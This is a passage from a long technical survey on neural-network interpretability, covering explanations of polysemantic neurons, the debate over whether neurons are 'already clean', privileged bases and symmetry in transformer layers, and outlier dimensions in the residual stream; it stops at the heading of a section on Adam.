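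"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes dividing activation space into regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the same later ReLU neurons are on, so the rest of the network acts as a linear function plus a constant. The paper reports that groups of nearby polytopes can have a single meaning even where a direction has several. This would distinguish non-linear coding from ordinary superposition, in which a feature keeps the same direction at any strength. The drawback is that the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

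Neurons might also have meaning only in combination. Three on-off neurons can label eight items with eight patterns, and each neuron is then on for four items that may have nothing in common. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) looked for groups of neurons that fire together in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, and found that features with related meanings reuse the same combinations. This fits the idea that neurons have meaning in combination, though the combinations are less arbitrary than in the three-neuron example.

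### Collisions by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed that features can end up on the same unit even when most units are free. They trained small networks to copy features through a hidden layer, with a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations.

To see what happens, take one feature and call its weights to the hidden units w₁, w₂ and so on. These start at small random values. The network uses the same weights to read the feature back out, so its copy of a feature with value 1 is s = w₁² + w₂² + …. The loss is (1 − s)² plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent then changes each positive weight wₖ at the rate

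4(1 − s)wₖ − λ

The first term is larger for larger weights, but the second is the same for all of them. Large weights therefore grow faster than small ones, and the small ones shrink to zero. In the end the feature occupies a single unit, the one that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

Random starting weights assign each feature to a neuron at random. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About 50 pairs therefore share a neuron, spread over about 47 neurons, while about 9,000 neurons have no feature.

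Whether a collision lasts depends on the signs of the two features' weights on the shared unit. If the signs match, each feature triggers the other's output, and training pushes the features apart. If the signs are opposite, the unwanted output is negative and the final ReLU removes it, leaving no error for training to correct. About half of the collisions should therefore last. The hidden units in this model have no ReLU, so a shared unit can be positive for one feature and negative for the other. A gated neuron can also do this, but an MLP neuron with a ReLU can't.

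Adding neurons should end polysemanticity caused by a shortage once there are as many neurons as features, but it reduces chance collisions only gradually. With n features and m neurons, the expected number of initial collisions is about n²/2m, so doubling the neurons only halves it. In the example, it would take about 500,000 neurons to get below one collision. Retraining from different random weights can test whether features share a neuron by chance or because they have something in common. Features that shared a neuron by chance should seldom share one in the retrained network, while those with something in common often should.

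### Choosing a different solution

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried to prevent neurons from mixing features. Their small networks had one layer of ReLU neurons and received sparse features compressed into fewer inputs. They found that solutions with the same loss could differ in how monosemantic they were. The more monosemantic ones had moderately negative biases (the constant added to each neuron's weighted sum), so Jermyn et al. steered training towards these solutions and got highly monosemantic networks without raising the loss.

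A small example suggests why this works. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is 1 for feature A and 0.4 for feature B. With a bias of 0, it fires for both. With a bias of −0.5, it outputs 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Small changes to the weights have no effect where the ReLU outputs zero, so training on inputs with only B no longer changes the neuron's weights, and it can specialise in A.

This is the clearest evidence that polysemanticity can be an accident of training, at least in networks of this size. If a network can reach the same error with monosemantic neurons, the need to reduce error can't explain the polysemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues also found that adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic, as both the shortage and the collision accounts predict. Some polysemantic neurons remained in the more monosemantic networks, and nobody has shown that the method works in a full-size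 language model.

### Protection against noise

A network may also spread features over several neurons so that no single failure matters. Consider four features and four neurons, with each feature represented by a pattern of halves:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

These patterns are orthogonal, so there is no superposition, but every neuron takes part in all four. If one feature is present and one neuron fails, that feature's dot product falls from 1 to 0.75 and the other dot products become 0.25 or −0.25. A threshold of 0.5 still identifies the correct feature. With one neuron per feature, the same failure would erase a feature.

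If this is why neurons mix, training with random failures should increase mixing, and removing a single neuron should do little damage. Removing one neuron often does little damage, but this is weak evidence, because a network with spare neurons can also withstand the loss by having duplicates of clean ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B uses six neurons to pick a word after "an", and any one of them can be removed without much harm because they all support the same choice. Noise can also have the opposite effect. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise on the hidden units can act like their penalty and lead to chance collisions.

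### One word with two meanings

All these explanations are based on the assumption that the neuron really has several meanings. Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa question this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (April 2026). Their example, described earlier, is a neuron that detects the word "bank" in either sense.

The study used 407 English words with at least two distinct senses and compared pairs of sentences covering all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning. For each pair, it measured how similar the MLP activations were on the target words. It tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

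In every model, sentences that shared a word but not a meaning had more similar activations than sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference between these averages by the difference between pairs that share both and pairs that share neither, which gives a ratio of 0.45 for Llama 2 70B. Across the layers of GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.29, as expected if the network gradually disambiguates the word.

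Some of this overlap may come from the input, because the same word always enters the network as the same vector. Ait Hou and Hwa found ratios of 0.71 to 0.88 for these input vectors too. They had proposed that a higher ratio inside the network would rule out the possibility that the overlap was simply inherited from the input, but the ratio is lower in most of GPT-2's layers. So the network's early handling of words could largely explain the overlap.

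They also found that, of the GPT-2 neurons that responded most reliably to a particular word, 67% barely distinguished its senses and only 0.1% distinguished them sharply. But correcting a standard polysemanticity score for word detectors reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because they corrected for only 50 detectors per word.

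One of the paper's examples seems to weaken its argument. An SAE feature for GPT-2 responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fired on 47.5% of inputs. The paper interprets this feature as encoding the form of words rather than a concept, but a feature that fires for 232 words can't be identifying any one of them. Overall, the paper is good evidence that ambiguous words inflate counts of polysemantic neurons, though probably not by enough to explain most of them. The evidence doesn't apply to a neuron that fires for both academic citations and Korean.

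### Are neurons already clean?

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors*, makes a much broader version of the same objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He argues that the famous examples of arbitrary mixing were misread, and that most came from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and then adds related ones. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then added "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

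If he is right, the features that share a neuron should be related, at least through intermediate steps. The shortage argument implies nearly the opposite, since combining features does the least harm when they never occur together, whatever they mean.

Cammarata's best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, unit 55 of layer mixed4e. He says it detects a V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also excite it, while round shapes inhibit it. If so, Olah and colleagues overlooked a shared property in the neuron's optimised images.

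In another case, a neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses in Base64 and on some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that they were "pr" words too, according to his account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*.

Cammarata also gives figures for whole networks:

- InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret.
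- In GPT-2 XL, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports.
- In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The InceptionV1 result is the most important evidence about causes. If the mixing disappeared while the number of neurons and the training images stayed the same, a shortage of neurons relative to what the images contain can't have been the whole cause. But Cammarata says that architectural problems made the later layers "overflow", which sounds like crowding caused by the network's design rather than its size. So the result may be better evidence of how to avoid a shortage than of whether there was one.

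The most serious objection is that his standard for a single meaning, "one main job, often with small related offshoots", is too loose. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes this point in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* and says that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's value, so a gated neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles.

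It is also easy to find something that the items on a list have in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that all of them are made in Italy. The example is meant to support Cammarata, but a clever enough reader could probably unify many random lists in the same way. A useful control would be to combine examples from two unrelated neurons and check how often the same procedure still finds one meaning.

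The V shape does not fully explain the neuron's response, because its optimised images also contained furry legs and whiskers, which are hard to see as V shapes. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. Testing the neuron on simple drawings of a V, with no cat or car, would help show how much of its response the shape explains, as drawings of curves did for the curve detectors.

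Another test would trace what excites the neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer et al., 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" ones according to the circuits that lead to it. If the same earlier V detectors excite unit 55 for both cats and cars, that would support Cammarata's explanation. If fur and eyes excite it in one case and windows and wheels in the other, it has at least two separate sources of input. Separate sources wouldn't settle the question, though, because InceptionV1 also processes left-facing and right-facing dogs separately before combining them to recognise dogs facing either way.

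The apparent progress on GPT-2 XL is also hard to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI's automatic explanations accounted for at least half of the variance in only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The new figure of 70% counts neurons judged to have one main meaning. The two figures are not directly comparable, as Mowshowitz points out about similar comparisons, because the earlier one measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activations, which can be hard to predict even when the neuron has one main meaning.

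Liu and colleagues, by contrast, broke the explanations of one neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B into parts, which fell into several well-separated groups by meaning. But they measured similarity between pieces of text, which would also separate "diy" from a phrase that the network treats as equivalent. The example therefore shows that the neuron needs several descriptions, but it doesn't show that the network uses the neuron for several things.

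Other critics doubt how much would follow even if Cammarata were right. Nanda told *Hindustan Times* that it is hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University calling the essay little more than a hunch. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

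Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audits preliminary. The essay still gives good reason to re-examine neurons that researchers dismissed after glancing at their top examples. Arora and colleagues' small neuron circuits are also easier to understand if neurons are reasonable units. But Shilov and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, could use small groups of neurons to explain part of the prediction on only about a tenth of prompts. For now, there is more evidence that arbitrary mixing is less common than researchers thought than there is evidence that it is rare.

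### Which causes can coexist

| Cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons (superposition) | Things that share a neuron seldom occur together; mixing ends when there are enough neurons; no rotation separates all the features | Toy models; phrase neurons in Pythia; no count of features in a real network |
| Features off the neurons' axes | Some rotation gives every feature its own coordinate | Principal components beat neurons in AlexNet, but random rotations do much worse |
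| Non-linear or compositional codes | Meaning changes with strength, or depends on a combination of neurons | Scaling activations changes InceptionV1's answers; related features reuse neuron groups |
| Chance collisions | Different training runs mix different things; doubling the neurons halves the collisions | Theory and toy models; not isolated in a large model |
| Protection against noise | Random failures in training increase mixing; losing one neuron does little harm | Redundancy is common, but clean copies would also produce it |
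| One meaning, badly described | One description predicts new cases; later layers treat the inputs alike; other training runs group the same things | Word detectors; V shapes in InceptionV1; preliminary audits of language models |

Most of these causes can operate in the same network. A layer might have enough neurons for its important features, with a few of those features landing on the same neuron by chance, while thousands of rare phrases share the remaining neurons. Storing extra copies of a feature to protect against noise makes a shortage worse, because each copy uses up a neuron. Even a shortage and a rotation can occur together. Scherlis and colleagues found that the best arrangements in their toy models divide features into blocks that don't interfere with one another, so one block can have more features than dimensions while another is only rotated relative to the neurons.

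For a single neuron and a given pair of inputs, though, a shared meaning competes with the other causes as an explanation. If later layers respond to the V shape and ignore whether it belongs to a cat or a car, "V shape" is the right description of the neuron, and there is no mixing to explain. If they combine the neuron with others to tell cats from cars, the neuron represents both cats and cars, even if training put them together because of the V shape.

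## When an architecture privileges a basis

Features that don't line up with the neurons' axes are surprising only if there was some reason to expect them to. The architecture provides part of that reason, because some layers treat their native axes differently from rotated ones. In other layers, the axes only reflect how the computer stores the numbers.

### The symmetry test

Suppose one step of a network computes h = Wx and the next computes y = Vh. For any rotation matrix R, we can replace W with RW and V with VR⁻¹. Every coordinate of h then measures something different, but the output is the same, because (VR⁻¹)(RW)x = VWx. If we can undo every rotation of a layer's activations by changing the neighbouring weights, the architecture gives the layer's axes no special status. *Toy Models* (Elhage et al.) uses this argument to explain why it makes no sense to study the individual coordinates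 of word vectors.

An activation function between the two steps breaks the symmetry. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). ReLU also turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), but if we rotate these inputs first, it turns both into (0, 0), and no later weights can recover the difference between them.

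ReLU does allow a few changes that leave the network's output the same. We can reorder the neurons, as long as we reorder their outgoing weights too. We can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, because ReLU(3x) = 3 × ReLU(x). A negative factor doesn't work, since ReLU(−2) is 0 but −ReLU(2) is −2. So the order and scale of ReLU neurons are arbitrary, but their axes are not. Tanh allows reordering and sign flips but not rescaling, and SiLU and GELU allow only reordering.

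### The parts of a transformer

In a transformer, the test gives different results for different parts:

| Activations | Changes that other weights can undo | Are single axes special? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling | Yes |
| Gated MLP neurons | Reordering, some rescaling | Yes |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Every rotation | No |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Every rotation that keeps one particular direction fixed | No |
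| Queries and keys within a head | Any invertible matrix, unless the model uses rotary positions | No |
| Values within a head | Any invertible matrix | No |

We can apply a rotation R to the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour if we also multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by R and each matrix that reads from it by R⁻¹.

Many current models normalise the vector before each layer with RMSNorm, which need not privilege a basis. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant called a gain. The division works the same way in any rotated basis, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The gains act on single coordinates, but since they only multiply, we can move them into the next weight matrix. If the gains are 2 and 1 and the next layer's weights are w₁ and w₂, the layer computes the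 same sum with weights 2w₁ and w₂ and no gains.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, a step that *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) dropped to make RMSNorm. The subtraction turns (2, 2) into (0, 0) but leaves (2, −2) unchanged, although both vectors have the same length. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). But that direction makes the same angle with every axis, and in a stream with 768 dimensions, we can still freely rotate the 767 dimensions perpendicular to it. LayerNorm therefore gives no single coordinate a special role.

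Engineers rely on this symmetry. *SliceGPT* (2024) first moves the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns every LayerNorm into an RMSNorm. Any rotation then leaves the outputs unchanged, so the method can choose rotations that make it easier to shrink the model by deleting rows and columns from its weight matrices. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the stream so that the model can run with four bits per number. The errors come from the deleting and the rounding, not from the rotations. The number of coordinates can also change without affecting the model's function, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to do this by embedding the stream in a wider one.

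All this assumes that each layer normalises only the copy of the stream that it reads, as is usual. If a model normalises the stream itself, the gains also scale what later layers read, and we can no longer move them all into neighbouring weights.

An attention head computes how much one token should draw on another by taking the dot product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), the dot product is 5. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), whose dot product is still 5. More generally, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix leaves the dot products unchanged if we apply the matching inverse to the keys. The query and key weights therefore affect the output only through their product.

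Rotary position encoding, which Llama and many other models use, removes some of the freedom to change the basis of queries and keys. It rotates fixed pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This privileges each pair, but not the individual coordinates within it.

The head then averages the tokens' value vectors and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Both steps are linear, so we can also multiply the values by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the output matrix. *TPLA* (2025) uses a related symmetry to divide compressed attention vectors among several processors. But we can't mix the values of different heads, because each head averages the tokens with its own weights. The natural unit within attention is therefore a whole head rather than a coordinate.

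**MLP layers.** The example at the start of this section covers MLP neurons with a ReLU. In a gated layer, the multiplication u × SiLU(g) also works neuron by neuron, so it would single out the axes even without the SiLU. For example, if u is (1, 1) and g is (1, −1), their product is (1, −1). If we rotate both by 45 degrees, they become (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), and their product is (0, 0).

Layers that use only this multiplication are called bilinear, and their axes are less firmly fixed than those of ReLU layers. For example, if two neurons compute x₁² and x₂² and later layers use only the sum, we can rotate (x₁, x₂) by any angle without changing the sum, so infinitely many other pairs of neurons could replace these two. This depends on the weights, and it fails if a later layer uses the two squares separately.

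### What follows from the symmetry

In a layer with a privileged basis, a feature's alignment with a neuron can affect the computation. However, training may not favour aligned features, and a particular trained network may not have them. For example, the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 and Pythia are all in layers with privileged bases. Training could also make the residual stream's axes special even though the architecture does not privilege them, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts each coordinate separately.

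The argument is still useful because it shows where interpreting single coordinates needs extra justification. The activation function gives at least some reason to look at an MLP neuron's axis rather than another, but any reason to single out a residual-stream coordinate has to come from the training process or from measurements of the trained model. To test whether training favours aligning features with the axes, researchers have changed the activation function and examined the resulting networks.

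### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function to encourage interpretable neurons. It multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by the neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

Large values get much larger shares, so they suppress small ones. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU maps the first to roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. This encourages a network to put strong signals on few neurons.

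Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU removed this penalty. The researchers trained pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, one with SoLU and LayerNorm and the other with a standard activation function. The two models in each pair performed about equally well, including in the largest pair, at about 50 billion parameters each.

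To compare interpretability, they sampled 60 neurons from each model in five of these pairs. A researcher who didn't know which model each neuron came from spent one or two minutes per neuron reading roughly 20 passages that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model size | Standard activation function | SoLU with LayerNorm |
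|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is substantial and consistent. For the largest pair, the percentages correspond to 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two versions, so SoLU's suppression of small values may not explain the whole gain.

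There is also good reason to think that SoLU hid some features instead of removing them. LayerNorm gives the same result if we multiply its whole input by a positive constant. When a feature is spread over many neurons and nothing else is active, SoLU shrinks it, but LayerNorm can scale it back up. Later layers can still use the feature, but researchers examine the activations before the LayerNorm, where the feature is small and easy to miss.

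Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing neurons before and after the LayerNorm, across their whole range of activation. In one test, a researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations were on unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the researchers had the same impression from a variety of other neurons. Adding the LayerNorm also restored normal performance, which they consider circumstantial evidence for superposition because it suggests that the network needed the features SoLU suppressed. The LayerNorm could also have helped by making training easier, which is why they originally added it.

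The researchers later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the interpretability measure. It covers only the strongest activations, which are the ones SoLU is designed to clean up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an activation function can change what neurons' strongest activations look like, but weak evidence that it makes neurons monosemantic. Both versions of each model had a privileged basis, so having one doesn't determine how well features line up with it.

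### Moving or removing the special axes

If activation functions cause features to line up with neurons, moving a function's special axes should move the features too. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested a version of this prediction by applying tanh along directions other than the neurons' axes in small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. One network had 24 neurons and 48 of these directions.

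Bird then rotated a narrow cone through the activation space and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it at each angle. After training, the vectors clustered around the new directions and did not align with the neurons' axes. The layer he examined had no activation function immediately before it, so tanh can't have produced the clusters just by limiting the size of the activations. Training must have shaped the weights to produce them. This is fairly direct evidence that training can align activations with whatever directions the activation function singles out, although many of the 48 directions had few or no vectors near them.

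An activation function can also avoid singling out any directions. It only has to change a vector's length without changing its direction:

f(x) = tanh(|x|) × x / |x|

For a vector on one axis, such as (3, 0), the rotation-symmetric version gives the same result as applying tanh to each coordinate, (0.995, 0). For (3, 4), it gives (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the input, while ordinary tanh gives (0.995, 0.999), which points closer to the diagonal. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared the two functions in autoencoders whose other parts treated all directions alike. With ordinary tanh, the activations tended to form separate clusters arranged symmetrically around the axes. With the rotation-symmetric version, they tended to stay spread out continuously.

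Preliminary results also linked the clusters to worse reconstruction. If these results hold, some of the structure that makes networks easier to interpret may reflect the activation function rather than the data, and may reduce performance. But this evidence comes from small networks and simple images, and a cluster of activations need not correspond to a single meaning. Bird also notes that rotation-symmetric networks can still form clusters if the task requires them.

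Even the hidden layers of such a network pass the symmetry test. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses this symmetry to simplify the connections between two hidden layers. Any weight matrix can be written as a rotation, a separate rescaling of each coordinate and another rotation. Both rotations can pass through the activation functions and into neighbouring weights, leaving each unit connected to just one unit in the next layer. Units with weak connections can then be removed with little effect. It would make little sense to ask what an individual neuron in the original network meant, because an equivalent network could have completely different neurons.

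### Would another network learn the same neurons?

Ordinary activation functions might also cause separately trained networks to learn the same neurons. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that this happens under certain conditions. They distinguish *weak alignment*, in which one network's layer is a linear function of another's plus a constant, from *strong alignment*, in which individual units match one to one, apart from their scale.

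Suppose one network has the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and another has ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Before the ReLU, each pair is a linear function of the other, so the layers are weakly aligned. After the ReLU, weighted sums of the first pair can bend only where x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0, while weighted sums of the second pair can bend only along the diagonals x₁ = ±x₂. If each network's next layer uses these neurons, the next layers can't be weakly aligned. So if two networks are weakly aligned at both this layer and the next, the neurons they use must match one to one.

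A neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on some of the data and its outgoing weights are not all zero. The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of matches:

share of matched neurons ≥ m / d

Here d is the width of the layer, and m is the smallest number of neurons that any network of this design could use to solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 700, at least 70% of the layer's neurons have a match. Harder tasks need more neurons, so more of them must have a match.

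Yamins and Nayebi show that, under stronger assumptions, weak alignment at the final layer alone forces the neurons to match in one earlier layer after another. The networks must be *minimal*, which roughly means that no unit in a layer is redundant. Exceptions have probability zero if the weights are spread evenly over all possible values. Trained weights aren't spread evenly, and Yamins and Nayebi list this case as an open question.

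Real language models may not meet these conditions closely. The largest OPT model has many dead neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B has some neurons that largely duplicate one another. By the strict measure described earlier, very few neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal across copies trained from different starting weights. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger, but they haven't measured it. The GPT-2 result suggests that either the ratio is low or the copies are not close enough to weak alignment for the theorem to be informative.

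Even a perfect match between neurons in two networks wouldn't show that a neuron has one meaning, since both networks could learn a neuron that responds to cats and to cars. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between axes that recur across systems and axes that line up with an interpretable property.

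For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi's results agree with the symmetry test. They predict matching units in MLP layers and matching heads in attention, but only weak alignment in the residual stream. This could explain why earlier researchers found little sign of special axes when they compared residual-stream coordinates in vision transformers. In language models, however, de Varda and colleagues found that hidden-state axes match across models slightly better than randomly rotated axes, a difference that the architecture alone does not explain.

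## Outlier dimensions and the axes of the residual stream

In many trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, often the same ones from layer to layer. The architecture gives no single coordinate a special role. If training also favored no direction, a strong feature would point in a random direction and spread over every coordinate. In a stream with 768 dimensions, a feature of length 20 would then add only about 0.7 to a typical coordinate.

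### Two coordinates in BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that two of the 768 coordinates in BERT-base, 308 and 381, were unusually important. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, which multiplies every coordinate by a gain and then adds a learned constant. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates whose gain and constant were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, and called these outlier dimensions.

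Setting the gains and constants of both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 of the model's 110 million weights, but it raised the model's loss at filling in hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of other coordinates gave an average loss of 2.31. In a version trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, zeroing the two coordinates lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points. Removing them before that further training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the model can learn to work without them.

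BERT is an imperfect example of the puzzle because it normalises the stream itself, so the gains affect everything that later layers read. But the same researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2, which normalises only the copy that each layer reads.

Training seems to make some coordinates special, but which ones depends on the run. The outliers are dimensions 308 and 381 in one published copy of BERT-base, but 218 and 674 in another, a retrained copy that Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) examined in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*.

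Puccetti and colleagues also found that the size of the original two coordinates correlated with how common the current token was in text like BERT's training data, much more strongly than the size of random coordinates did. Without the outliers, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom, and its attention heads stopped concentrating on punctuation and special marker tokens.

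This is good evidence that the outliers are involved in handling word frequency, but a correlation doesn't show that they are "driven by" it. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in models of proteins or audio, and suggest that this might be because these models have small vocabularies. But they found two in a vision transformer, and removing both reduced accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Word frequency can't be the whole explanation, because images contain no words.

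The same coordinates stand out in the attention weights. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, measured how strongly attention layers read from and write to each coordinate of the residual stream. Attention writes unusually strongly to coordinate 308 in eight of BERT's 12 layers, and to coordinate 1512 in all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. Dewage and colleagues call such coordinates candidate communication channels, but large weights don't show what, if anything, the layers communicate through them.

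### Rounding errors and first tokens

Outlier dimensions became a practical problem in 2022, when Tim Dettmers and colleagues tried to run large language models with low-precision numbers. Suppose most entries of a vector lie between −1 and 1, but one is 20. An eight-bit format that covers the range from −20 to 20 in 254 equal steps has a step size of about 0.16, so the ordinary entries can take only 13 values. With four bits, the step is almost 3, and the ordinary entries all round to zero. According to *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026), Dettmers and colleagues proposed keeping the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and storing the rest in eight. Rotating the stream, as QuaRot does, also helps because it spreads the large value over many coordinates.

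In many language models, some of the largest values occur only on a few tokens, especially the first one in the text. These values are often called massive activations, after a 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues. They can occur in the same coordinates as ordinary outliers, but an outlier dimension is large on tokens throughout the text.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separated the two experimentally in *From Attention to Activation*. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its scores into weights that add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient default because every later token can attend to it. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the softmax denominator, so the weights can add up to less than 1. If a head gives three tokens a score of −3 each, the usual weights are a third each, but the new ones add up to only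 0.13.

In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, this change reduced how often the first token got the most attention from 53% to 2%. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 7,018 to 1,134 on the first token, but only from 1,015 to 968 on the other tokens. The need to attend to something therefore explains much of the first token's high attention and large activations, but not the outlier dimensions on other tokens.

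### A test for special axes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. They needed a measure that did not depend on choosing a cut-off for "large", so they used kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the coordinates of one activation vector, and μ is their average. Raising the differences from μ to the fourth power gives extreme coordinates a very large influence. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. Adding a single value of 20 to 767 such numbers that lie between about −3 and 3 raises the kurtosis to about 91.

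If no axis is special, the argument goes, each feature should point in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction are approximately normally distributed, and so are the coordinates of a sum of several features. Their kurtosis should therefore be about 3. In the trained model, it was far higher, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it to almost exactly 3.

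A kurtosis well above 3 therefore indicates that the axes are special. A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that they are not, because a model with one feature per axis would also have this value if the features' values were normally distributed. Kurtosis also depends so heavily on a few extreme coordinates that it gives very little information about the hundreds of others.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. LayerNorm was an obvious candidate because it has a separate gain for each coordinate. They replaced it with a version that has one gain for the whole vector and doesn't subtract the mean. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

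Another possibility was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers together, so a network might benefit from keeping signals of different sizes in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the trained model's weights. This changed the loss very little, by less than the difference between training runs with different random starting weights.

They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation, so all the layers worked in one basis and the stream used another. The vectors had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream, but they had heavy tails after rotation into the layers' shared basis. In a second model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared both in the stream and in the layers' bases. Both models learned as well as the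 ordinary one.

These experiments show that transformers don't need special axes in the residual stream, and that the outliers come from something in training that affects all the layers when they share a basis. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to the Adam optimizer because it was the strongest remaining influence favoring particular axes.

### Why Adam prefers some axes

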